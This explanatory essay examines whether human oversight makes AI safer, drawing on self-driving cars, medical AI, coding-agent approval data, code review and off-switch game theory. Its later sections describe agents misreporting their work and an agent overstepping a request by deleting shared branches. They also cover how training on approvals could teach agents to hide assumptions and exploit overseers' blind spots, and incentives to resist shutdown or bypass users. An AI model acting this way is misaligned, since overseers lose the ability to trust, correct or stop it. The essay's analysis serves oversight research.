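Utah had already tried staged review with Doctronic, whose AI renews existing prescriptions. According to Stanford University's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, physicians were to check the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) protested in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the state made it. The state kept the programme but removed two drugs. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription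 refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the AI's decisions generally matched physicians' judgement. However, the sample was small and Doctronic's physicians supplied the data, so the state has begun an independent review.

Nolla met the licensing board before its launch, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. This makes it harder for the company to act as the judge of its own success. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, still objects to AI practising medicine by itself and doubts it can meet the standards that apply to people.

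### Drivers who only watch

Many new cars can keep their lane and their distance from the vehicle ahead, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. This is called partial automation, and it puts the driver on the loop. In 2024, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, studied Nissan and BMW cars with these systems and found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

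Automatic emergency braking has a much better record than partial automation. The institute estimates that, combined with a collision warning, it halves crashes in which a car runs into the one ahead. The two technologies use similar sensors and are often in the same car. Emergency braking monitors for danger while a person drives, whereas partial automation does much of the driving while a person monitors it.

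People are bad at that kind of watching. In another of the institute's studies, 14 people drove Teslas for more than 12,000 miles with the Autopilot system on, and the cars issued 3,858 warnings to pay attention, about one every three miles. Drivers learned how long they could wait before a warning escalated. In 2024, the institute rated the safeguards on 14 partial automation systems and gave 11 of the systems a poor rating.

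A closely studied failure of human supervision happened in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, when an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a dark road. A paid operator sat at the wheel to intervene if the automated system failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) reported its investigation in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*.

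The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, from about 110 metres away. The software classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and with each change it discarded the history it needed to predict her path. It recognised the danger just over a second before the impact but then waited another second, because Uber's engineers had added a delay to prevent needless braking. They had also left emergency stops to the operator, who received a warning only 0.2 seconds before the crash.

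The operator had been looking at a phone for about a third of the trip. The board named this distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. It also blamed Uber for supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about complacency, a predictable result of watching a machine that rarely needs intervention. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one some months earlier. It had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's system was in control. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17.

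Prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The operator's position was therefore similar to that of the lawyer who is given an approve button so that somebody can take the blame.

### Cars without a driver

Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, abandoned partial automation after trying it on its own employees. Reuters reported in 2017 that cameras had filmed them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones while the cars travelled at up to 56 miles an hour. The company decided to build cars that would never need a passenger to take over. It tested these cars for years with trained people at the wheel, and opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020.

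Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), most of them Waymo employees, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*. The cars had 92 per cent fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, 96 per cent fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, and 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. By September 2025 the cars had covered 127 million miles, and the company put the reduction in serious-injury crashes at about 90 per cent.

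Such comparisons are difficult because Waymo chooses where its cars go. Its early miles were mostly on city streets in places with mild weather, while a national average would also include motorways, snow and country roads. Kusano and colleagues therefore used human crash rates from the same cities and kinds of road, and adjusted for the busier districts where Waymo often drives.

They also had to allow for minor crashes that people never report, whereas Waymo must report nearly all of its own. American officials estimate that police records omit about 32 per cent of injury crashes. Adjusting for this makes human drivers look worse, but the adjustment is too small to explain the gap. If people have 100 injury crashes for every 20 of Waymo's, the police will have recorded 68 of them, and Waymo's total would still be 71 per cent lower than that.

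Insurance claims provide another check because they reflect who was at fault. Di Lillo and colleagues (2024), a team from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, examined 25.3 million miles of driverless travel. They found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injuries than among human drivers. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when compared with people driving recent car models, many of which had emergency braking.

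These figures still compare Waymo with all drivers, including tired and drunk ones, so a careful, sober driver would come closer to Waymo's record. Deaths are too rare for a firm conclusion. At the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would be expected to have only one or two fatal crashes over Waymo's 127 million miles. The evidence on injuries is much stronger, and the most plausible biases are too small to reverse it.

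Waymo's record is evidence that a machine can drive better than people in these places. It does not show that a supervisor would make Waymo's cars more dangerous, since nobody has compared the same cars with and without one. People also still help remotely. At a confusing road closure, a car can send a remote worker a request for directions while its software keeps driving. The worker has to answer a specific question, not spot an emergency and react within seconds.

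### What separates the successes from the failures

Time explains part of the contrast. Swedish radiologists could look at a mammogram for as long as they needed, and Nolla's first 100 patients had to wait for a physician. The Uber operator had less than six seconds, and the warning came too late to use. But the chest radiologists had no time limit, spent nearly three minutes on each patient and still gained nothing from the AI, so having enough time doesn't guarantee a benefit.

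Those radiologists were also doing the work themselves rather than watching the AI do it, which rules out inattention as the main explanation. But they had no separate part of the job. They and the AI judged the same image, and they had to combine the two opinions. In Sweden, by contrast, the software sorted the examinations and the radiologists decided whom to recall. In the Penda clinics, the clinician treated the patient and the software checked for mistakes.

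Having people do the task themselves, instead of watching a machine do it, matters most when trouble is rare and sudden. The best evidence for this is the contrast between emergency braking and partial automation, because the two use very similar cars and sensors. The other cases differ in too many ways to show which difference caused the results. For example, Waymo's software was far better than Uber's in 2018, and a good enough machine can succeed without anyone watching it.

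A lawyer who drafts a lease while software checks it for dangerous clauses is in much the same position as a driver with emergency braking. If she instead watches an agent negotiate with the landlord by email, her position is closer to the Uber operator's.

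## Can people reliably supervise AI agents?

It is harder for a lawyer to supervise an agent negotiating a lease by email than to check a finished draft, because the agent keeps sending messages, opening files and revising its plan while she reviews its work. An early mistake can also affect dozens of later steps. If the agent takes a step every three seconds for 40 minutes, it will take 800 steps. If the lawyer needs 15 seconds to understand each one, she will finish checking 2 hours and 40 minutes after the agent stops.

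The person supervising an agent is usually also the person using it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that users have to pursue their own goal while approving the agent's actions, judging whether those actions are correct and foreseeing what could go wrong. For example, a baker who wants her lease signed by Friday delays it every time she stops to check the agent's work. Most of the agent's actions are harmless, so careful checking rarely finds a problem and she has little reason to continue. She also cannot rely on the agent's own account, because agents sometimes misreport what they have done.

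The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. The more a machine does, the less its operator practises the work and the less they know about what is happening at any moment. Yet the operator still has to take over when something unusual happens that the machine cannot handle.

Skill fades over months or years, but situation awareness, which means perceiving and understanding what is happening around you, can disappear within minutes. The Uber operator in Tempe could presumably still drive but had lost situation awareness while looking at a phone. A lawyer who has not drafted a lease for five years might follow every email and still miss a bad fire clause because their skill has faded.

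Even a skilled and attentive person can show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion when other evidence shows it is wrong. The lawyer might have the landlord's letter asking for a £9,000 deposit open in front of her and still approve the agent's figure of £6,000.

### What users of coding agents approve

Most of the measurements come from Anthropic and concern its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) says that the agent asked for permission before every file change and command by default. In March 2026, *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests. It also described approval fatigue, the decline in attention when a person must approve many requests that are nearly all harmless. By August, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the acceptance rate at 97 per cent.

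A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97. Users also rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude showed them before starting work, so they do object to some proposals. But people may reject a plan because they would rather do the job another way, so this figure is weak evidence of how well they spot danger.

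Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either used a mode that skips permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about a type of command, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let the agent approve everything in about 20 per cent of sessions, while people who had completed around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9 per cent of steps compared with 5 per cent for new users.

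Anthropic thinks experienced users now let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong, which moves them from being in the loop to being on it. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that the longest unattended runs now last more than 40 minutes. But interruption rates don't measure whether people interrupt at the right moments.

Anthropic tested that more directly by paying 1,053 professional testers to do coding tasks in a practice environment. At some point in each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Anthropic also tested auto mode, in which a second AI model, called a classifier, approves or blocks each action, on the same commands.

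| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People caught 13.6 per cent of the dangerous commands, while the classifier caught 89 per cent. Having a person check every command as well would have raised the number caught from 937 to only 943. People caught about 15 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5 per cent of those it missed, so they did worst on the commands for which a second check would have been most useful.

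The testers also did worse as they went on, blocking about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. This fits approval fatigue, although the testers who reached 50 requests may have been those who worked fastest.

The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people working on a real company's database would probably do better. Anthropic, which ran the comparison, also wanted to make auto mode the default. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still catch fewer than half as many as the classifier.

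Anthropic's data from real use are weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But people chose which mode to use, so the two groups may have done different kinds of work.

The classifier is weak at judging what the user has agreed to. A user at Anthropic once asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a project), and it tried to delete shared copies on a remote server, although the user may have meant only the local ones. In March, Anthropic tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped like this, and the classifier missed 17 per cent. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic said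 that switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that constant requests for approval do not make people behave safely, but notes that the classifier still let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in the August experiment.

Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. They may do this better if they no longer face dozens of trivial requests a day, or worse because they have not been following the agent's earlier work.

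### When output grows faster than reviewing

Companies that use coding agents usually also have a colleague review each proposed change (a "pull request") before it joins the main program. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied what happened to this review at a software company where, in June 2025, the chief technology officer ordered a doubling of output with AI. They followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

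The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer went from 21 pull requests a month to 44. Because the company also had more developers, total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as much to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
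| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests by the end of the period, although the share they reviewed fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 at the end. The number with written human comments rose from 39 to about 65, and the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, and roughly doubled the number they approved without comment.

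He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The automated reviewers may have replaced people adequately, or human review may not have been catching many serious faults. Any damage may also take longer to appear, since these measures miss security holes, outages and code that nobody will understand in two years.

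The study covers one company with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, where developers chose when to start using AI. It is stronger evidence about the bottleneck than about its consequences. Human review broke down even though the reviewers were experienced professionals who had not written the code, so having someone other than the user check the work does not solve the problem if that person's time stays fixed.

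### Losing the skill to check

The best-known modern test of Bainbridge's concern about fading skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for growths. AI software can mark suspected growths on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such software in late 2021. The study included only procedures done without AI, 795 in the three months before the software arrived and 648 in the three months after.

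Before, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of patients. Afterwards, the figure was 22.4 per cent, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). In earlier research, doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when the software was on, which may explain the fall.

The study compared two periods instead of randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed between them. *Augmentation or erosion?* mentions seasonal variation and a different mix of patients. The later group included more men, who have adenomas more often, so that difference cannot explain the result. But the study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical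 AI, also advises caution about blaming AI alone. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, found per procedure did not change, although these were rare.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures, without AI, then with it, then without it again. They counted patients in whom the doctor found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

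| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | n/a | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced doctors (growths of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, less experienced doctors (growths of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths with AI, and neither group did significantly worse after it was removed. Most of the apparent lasting gain in the bottom row disappears when the analysis adjusts for which doctors did the procedures, because three doctors with below-average detection rates did few of them in the last phase. The trial could still have missed a moderate decline, since the confidence interval for experienced doctors includes a fall in detection rate from 28 to about 23 per cent.

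Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once doctors stop using AI. Even temporary deskilling could harm patients if a doctor who uses AI every day has to work without it during an outage. A three-year study by Okumura and colleagues found that doctors' unaided detection rates held steady after AI was introduced, though without AI those rates might have improved over that time.

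*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems fair. Even so, in a survey of American health workers reported by Scientific American, 77 per cent of physicians and 70 per cent of nurses worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI. Colonoscopy studies may understate the risk from agents, because the doctors studied still guided the camera and inspected the bowel themselves, while a lawyer who hands all her drafting to an agent no longer practises drafting at all.

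### How careless approval could train worse agents

Mitchell and colleagues combine these problems into the claim that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising an agent wears down the attention, judgement and expertise that supervision requires. The evidence for this claim is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports a loss of attention within a session. The colonoscopy studies leave a lasting loss of skill uncertain, and they concern people who use AI for help with a task rather than people who supervise it.

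Their most original argument is that poor oversight could affect how agents are trained. Developers train models partly on human feedback and often judge agents by how many tasks they complete and how rarely users object. Suppose the baker's agent can present its plan for the lease in two ways. One version includes the sentence "I have assumed you accept the landlord's fire clause," and 70 per cent of users approve it. The other leaves the assumption out, and 95 per cent approve. If the developer counts approvals as successes, training will favour the second version, and the next user will be even less likely to notice the clause.

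Training an agent on user approvals can weaken oversight even if nobody intends it to. When a tired user approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, the system receives the same signal as if an alert user had checked every line. In Anthropic's experiment, people approved 86 per cent of the dangerous commands, so a training process that treated each click as a considered judgement would have reinforced the dangerous behaviour most of the time. An agent could also learn which kinds of failure its users tend to miss.

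Mitchell and colleagues describe this loop as a possibility, and no experiment has shown it in a deployed agent. Each link is plausible, since people do approve actions carelessly, and chatbot users have given good ratings to conversations that could distort their beliefs. The loop's strength depends on how developers use approvals. They could break it by ignoring routine approvals, or by having fresh reviewers re-examine a sample of approved actions and training on those judgements instead.

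### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The paper lists more than 20 remedies, some for the companies that build agents and some for the organisations that use them. Most come from research on older kinds of automation. The table applies the main ones to a law firm.

| Remedy | What the firm would do | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding first | The lawyer writes down the longest term she would accept before she sees the agent's proposal | Experiments with single answers found less overreliance, though much remained |
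| Questions about assumptions | The agent asks which assumption her approval depends on | An experiment with AI-written plans found less overreliance |
| Batch review | The agent finishes a set of related changes and shows them together | Proposal. Users reject plans far more often than single actions |
| Automatic checks | Software blocks dangerous actions, leaving her the matters of judgement | Anthropic's classifier caught far more than people did |
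| Planted errors | A colleague slips a false deposit figure into the agent's work to see if she notices | Anthropic used one to measure attention. Whether they improve it is unknown |
| Rotation and breaks | She hands over to a colleague after an hour | Proposal for agents. People caught less as sessions went on |
| Separate roles | The person who approves the lease gains nothing from its going through | Proposal |
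| Practice without AI | She drafts one lease a month by hand | Proposal. The Norwegian doctors did about as well after AI as before it |

Firms usually have no idea how good their overseers are, and planted errors address this problem where the other remedies do not. Suppose the lawyer reviews 200 actions a day and the agent makes one serious mistake in every 1,000. She meets a real mistake about once a week, and if she misses it, the firm may never find out. If a colleague plants two mistakes a day, the firm has 40 results after a month. If she catches 30 of them, her true catch rate is probably between 60 and 86 per cent. The firm can then decide whether that is good enough, or give her a break when she starts to miss planted mistakes. But the test covers only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant, and the firm has to make sure that any planted mistakes she misses do no harm.

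Mitchell and colleagues also suggest watching for signs of fatigue, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same. They propose tracking whether reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise, and whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its user tires. Both of these ideas are new and untested. The researchers acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use against employees. Reviewers could also learn to game the measures, for instance by leaving a page open for another minute.

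Nearly all these remedies take time, which reviewers lack. At the company that He and colleagues studied, reviewers were already approving about half of all pull requests without comment. Asking them to write down their own view first would improve some reviews but leave more code unreviewed, unless the company hired more reviewers or accepted less output. Automatic checks and batch review save reviewers' attention, so it makes sense to start with those and keep the more demanding remedies for actions that are hard to undo.

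### Will people adapt?

One objection is that these problems are temporary, because people learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete and may learn the same about agents. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise in advance or follow as they happen. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people's habits to catch up. The brain recordings they cite from the small and disputed essay-writing experiment add little to the argument.

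The evidence suggests that people do adapt, though perhaps not in a way that supports the objection. Experienced Claude Code users stopped approving each step and interrupted more often. This is sensible if most requests are trivial, and it may well save their attention for the important ones. But it also relies on them noticing problems as they happen, which people did badly in partly automated cars. Researchers could test this by planting dangerous actions in long, unattended runs and comparing how many new and experienced users catch.

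### Will better tools be enough?

A second objection is that tools such as clearer explanations, better logs and well-designed screens will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and several of their remedies are tools. But they point out that explanations can increase misplaced trust, and that a better screen can't shorten a reviewer's shift or stop a manager from rewarding speed.

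Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) came closest to a field test in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*. For three months they followed eight tutors on a university statistics course whose 159 students could use an AI learning assistant. Besides teaching and marking, each tutor had to read at least five of the assistant's conversations a week and write feedback on how it should have behaved. By the sixth week, the tutors were calling the oversight work tiring, boring and tedious. Their main complaint was that they could not tell whether their feedback changed anything.

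In the ninth week, the researchers introduced a new interface that let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share interesting ones with each other, message students and receive comments on their own feedback. The researchers also changed the assistant's instructions once, using what the tutors had written so far, to make its explanations shorter and its hints less revealing.

Some of this helped. Tutors liked being able to choose which conversations to read, and sharing them created what one called "a sense of community". Most also reported feeling more competent. But they still found the work repetitive and doubted that it mattered. The lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback before letting it affect what students saw, so for most of the term it changed nothing, and a better screen could not have fixed that.

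The new interface also did little to bring the tutors closer to the students. The conversations were anonymous and students could not reply to messages, which protected the students' privacy but removed the part of tutoring that the tutors valued most.

The tutors also had no agreed standard. One noticed that he or a colleague might treat something as a problem in one chat and its opposite as a problem in the next. An interface can show people where they disagree, but Faas and colleagues argue that somebody with authority over the course has to decide what the assistant should do. Otherwise, whichever tutor opens the conversation decides. A law firm would face the same difficulty if one lawyer thought its agent should give way on break clauses to save the deal and another thought it never should.

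The study was small, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. It measured how they experienced the work, not how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught, so it cannot show that people who are happier overseeing an AI do it better. Enjoyment and good oversight may even conflict, because several tutors enjoyed learning from the assistant's answers, and the researchers warn that people who learn a subject from an AI may become less able to judge it independently.

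## Does keeping people involved make advanced AI safer?

A person could make an agent safer by correcting its mistakes, telling it what they want, or switching it off. Suppose the baker's agent is about to accept a landlord's offer of a ten-year lease. Her lawyer might notice that the agent has misread the rent clause and correct the mistake. The baker might say she never wanted to commit for ten years, which nobody could have learned from the lease. Or she might switch the agent off because something feels wrong.

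These correspond to three separate safety claims: that people correct mistakes, reveal what they want, and keep the power to stop the system. Each can be false while the others are true. An agent that reads contracts better than any lawyer needs no help with the rent clause, but it may still not know what the baker wants. An agent that gets both right today could still be impossible to stop if it later makes a mistake.

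### Why a machine might let people switch it off

The computer scientist Stuart Russell explains the difficulty of stopping a capable machine with the remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Nearly any goal is enough to make a machine resist an off switch, even without a survival instinct, because the machine cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, including Dragan and Russell (2016), looked for a design that would remove this incentive. They used an assistance game, in which a person and a machine work towards the same goal but only the person knows what it is. The machine does well only if the outcome is good for the person, so it has a reason to find out what she wants. In the off-switch game, the machine can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the person to let it go ahead or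 switch it off.

Suppose the agent is unsure how the baker feels about long leases. Accepting the offer is worth +10 to her with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, so accepting immediately is worth 9 − 2 = 7 on average. If the agent waits for her decision and she always decides correctly, she approves the good lease and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The agent gains 2 by waiting because it learns from her decision whether the lease is good for her. If it were already certain that she would like the lease, it would gain nothing.

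Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability ε, whether the lease is good or bad. She loses 9ε by stopping good leases and 2ε by approving bad ones, so deferring is worth 9 − 11ε. Deferring beats acting only when ε is below 2/11, or about 0.18. If the agent becomes 99 per cent sure that she would like the lease, the limit falls to about 0.02. The more certain the agent is about what its user wants, the more reliable she has to be for deferring to be worthwhile.

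The kind of mistake she makes also matters. The table uses the original lease, for which acting without her is worth 7.

| The person | Good leases she stops | Bad leases she approves | Value of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0% | 0% | 9.0 |
| Errs occasionally | 10% | 10% | 7.9 |
| Errs often | 25% | 25% | 6.25 |
| Approves nearly everything | 0% | 86% | 7.3 |
| Is too cautious | 25% | 0% | 6.75 |

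The person who approves nearly everything approves bad leases as often as the testers in Anthropic's coding experiment approved dangerous commands. The agent still gains slightly by asking her if asking has no downside, but she prevents little of the harm. The cautious person stops every bad lease, yet the agent would do better on average without asking her. A machine's willingness to defer to someone is therefore poor evidence that the person is preventing harm.

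Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. This seems optimistic for someone reading a lease, where the most expensive clause may also be the hardest to understand. They also argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the toddler an off switch. That is sensible, but it leaves the machine to judge who is competent to stop it.

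Making the agent as uncertain as possible would not solve the problem, because an agent with no idea what the baker wants would keep deferring but have nothing useful to propose.

### What the argument assumes

The agent's uncertainty has to cover the right possibilities. Suppose a programming error makes the agent value the bad lease at +20 instead of −20. It then calculates that the baker benefits whether the lease is good or bad, so if she tells it to stop, it concludes that she has made a mistake and signs.

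Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, worked through a similar case. The machine has faulty values one time in ten, and in half of those cases it ignores the person and causes a loss of 50. The average loss of 2.5 exceeds the maximum possible gain of 2, so no instructions can make the machine worth using. A version hard-coded to obey a stop command is worth using, with an average value of 0.9, but the problem returns if the machine can avoid the situations in which the command works.

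Carey concludes that an off switch should depend on one small, verified component rather than on the machine's whole model of human values. This is persuasive because people most need an off switch when the rest of the design has failed. Microsoft's draft rules also require its own models to accept shutdown.

Another assumption is that the person knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a helpful machine can have reason to bypass even a perfectly rational person. In the paper's example, an agent has code for deleting files. The agent knows whether the code suits an old or a new operating system, but only the user knows which system she has.

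| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| User has the old system | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| User has the new system | −1 (nothing happens) | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely. If the agent always asks, the user does best by approving on the new system and refusing on the old one, which is worth 1 on average. If the agent runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. The user therefore loses one of the decisions under the best joint policy, even though the agent has the right goal and makes no mistake.

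If the agent told the user everything it knows, this would be solved, because she could make every decision herself. But the agent can defer to her less when it tells her only part of what it knows, or when she gets more information of her own. So a short summary of an agent's 800 steps might not strengthen her control, even if it improves the results.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person is the machine's only source of information about the goal. A machine that could read the baker's old emails might disable the switch, read the emails and decide for itself. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds that a machine might not value learning, or might doubt that the person's response would reveal her real preferences.

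Deference can also make results worse. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) shows that when people are not perfectly rational, a robot that correctly infers their preferences can always do better than one that follows literal orders. The paper still suggests that robots should err on the side of obedience. This makes sense because obedience helps protect people when a robot has inferred their preferences incorrectly, but a company that judges its agents only by average results will be tempted to give up that protection.

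### Learning what people want

Until recently, researchers had mostly solved assistance games with about ten possible goals or fewer. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) had an assistant help someone build a house in the building game Minecraft, though the assistant couldn't see the plan. The plan could be any of more than 10^400 possible houses.

A standard learning method failed because most of the blocks the assistant placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero instead trains a network to predict both the goal and the person's next actions, then uses those predictions to plan. With a simulated builder, its assistant built 26 per cent of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built only 3 per cent.

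Real players rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for an expert human. They were impressed that it learned from corrections. When a player removed one or two wrong blocks, AssistanceZero removed others like them.

This is good evidence that people can reveal what they want through ordinary behaviour, without approving each step. But the players had the plan in front of them, whereas the baker may not know what she thinks of a ten-year lease until she reads one. The simulated builder was also based on recordings of only five people. An assistant that learns from a narrow range of people may misread someone who works differently.

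Laidlaw and colleagues propose training language models in the same way. A simulated user would have a hidden task, and a second model would judge the result. CollabLLM already works much like this. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies assistance games to clarifying questions and deliberately gives the assistant an imperfect model of its user.

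Finding the exact best strategy is still impractical in general. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) identifies a class of games in which one step is enough. When several moves serve the task equally well, the person picks the one that reveals the goal, and the machine interprets it as a hint. This depends on each side expecting the other to reason that way.

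People's knowledge of their own wishes should remain useful even when AI outperforms them at the task. An AI that drafts leases perfectly still cannot account for a plan the baker has told nobody about. But she may only need to answer a few questions at the start, which is much less involvement than supervising the work.

### Judging work that people could not do themselves

An AI's mistakes get harder to correct as it improves. Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot easily judge. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) tested some simple methods on questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language.

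In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, then discussed them with a version of GPT-3.5 and answered again. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot was right about 75 per cent of the time. People scored about 55 per cent alone and 71 per cent after the conversation. Participants who first read arguments for both answers did better when the chatbot was wrong, but not overall.

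The results imply that people reached the right answer in about 82 per cent of cases when the chatbot was right and 38 per cent when it was wrong. Even the 38 per cent figure overstates how well people did, because in 20 of the 72 successes it includes, the chatbot had switched to the correct answer.

Suppose people with this record oversaw the agent in the lease example, stopping 18 per cent of good leases and approving 62 per cent of bad ones. If 75 per cent of the agent's proposals were good, acting would be worth 2.5 and deferring 3.0. If 90 per cent were good, acting would be worth 7 and deferring 6.1. The same overseers would therefore improve results with the weaker agent and worsen them with the better one. This comparison is rough, since a better agent would also make different mistakes, which might be harder to spot.

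More time did not solve the problem. In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each, spending about 20 minutes researching each question online. They all saw GPT-4's answer, which was again right 75 per cent of the time, and some also saw its suggestions about what to check. The groups scored 73 per cent with the suggestions and 74 per cent without them. After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour information that supports what they already believe.

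Ten other people did the research without any AI and also averaged 73 per cent. Two of them did better than all 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group is too small to show that seeing the answers made people do worse, but the result is a reason to let some overseers reach their own conclusion before seeing the AI's.

The paper also re-examined a more hopeful experiment from 2022, in which people working with a chatbot did better than either did alone. On factual questions, people did worse when they questioned the chatbot for longer. They may have succeeded by answering what they knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest. That strategy will work less well as models come to know more of what people know.

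Debate, in which AI systems argue for different answers and a person decides, has produced more encouraging results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debates about ten scientific and technological discoveries raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. The experiment prevented judges from relying on answers they already knew, so the improvement came from the debates. However, the judges were still wrong more than two times in five, and weaker AI models did not improve when they acted as judges.

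*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) studies a narrower use, in which a weaker judge scores a stronger model's answers for training. It also cites tests of four oversight methods, all of which succeeded less often as the supervised system grew stronger. According to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using these methods in production. They are worth researching, but it is too early to rely on them.

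### What a person watching could have changed

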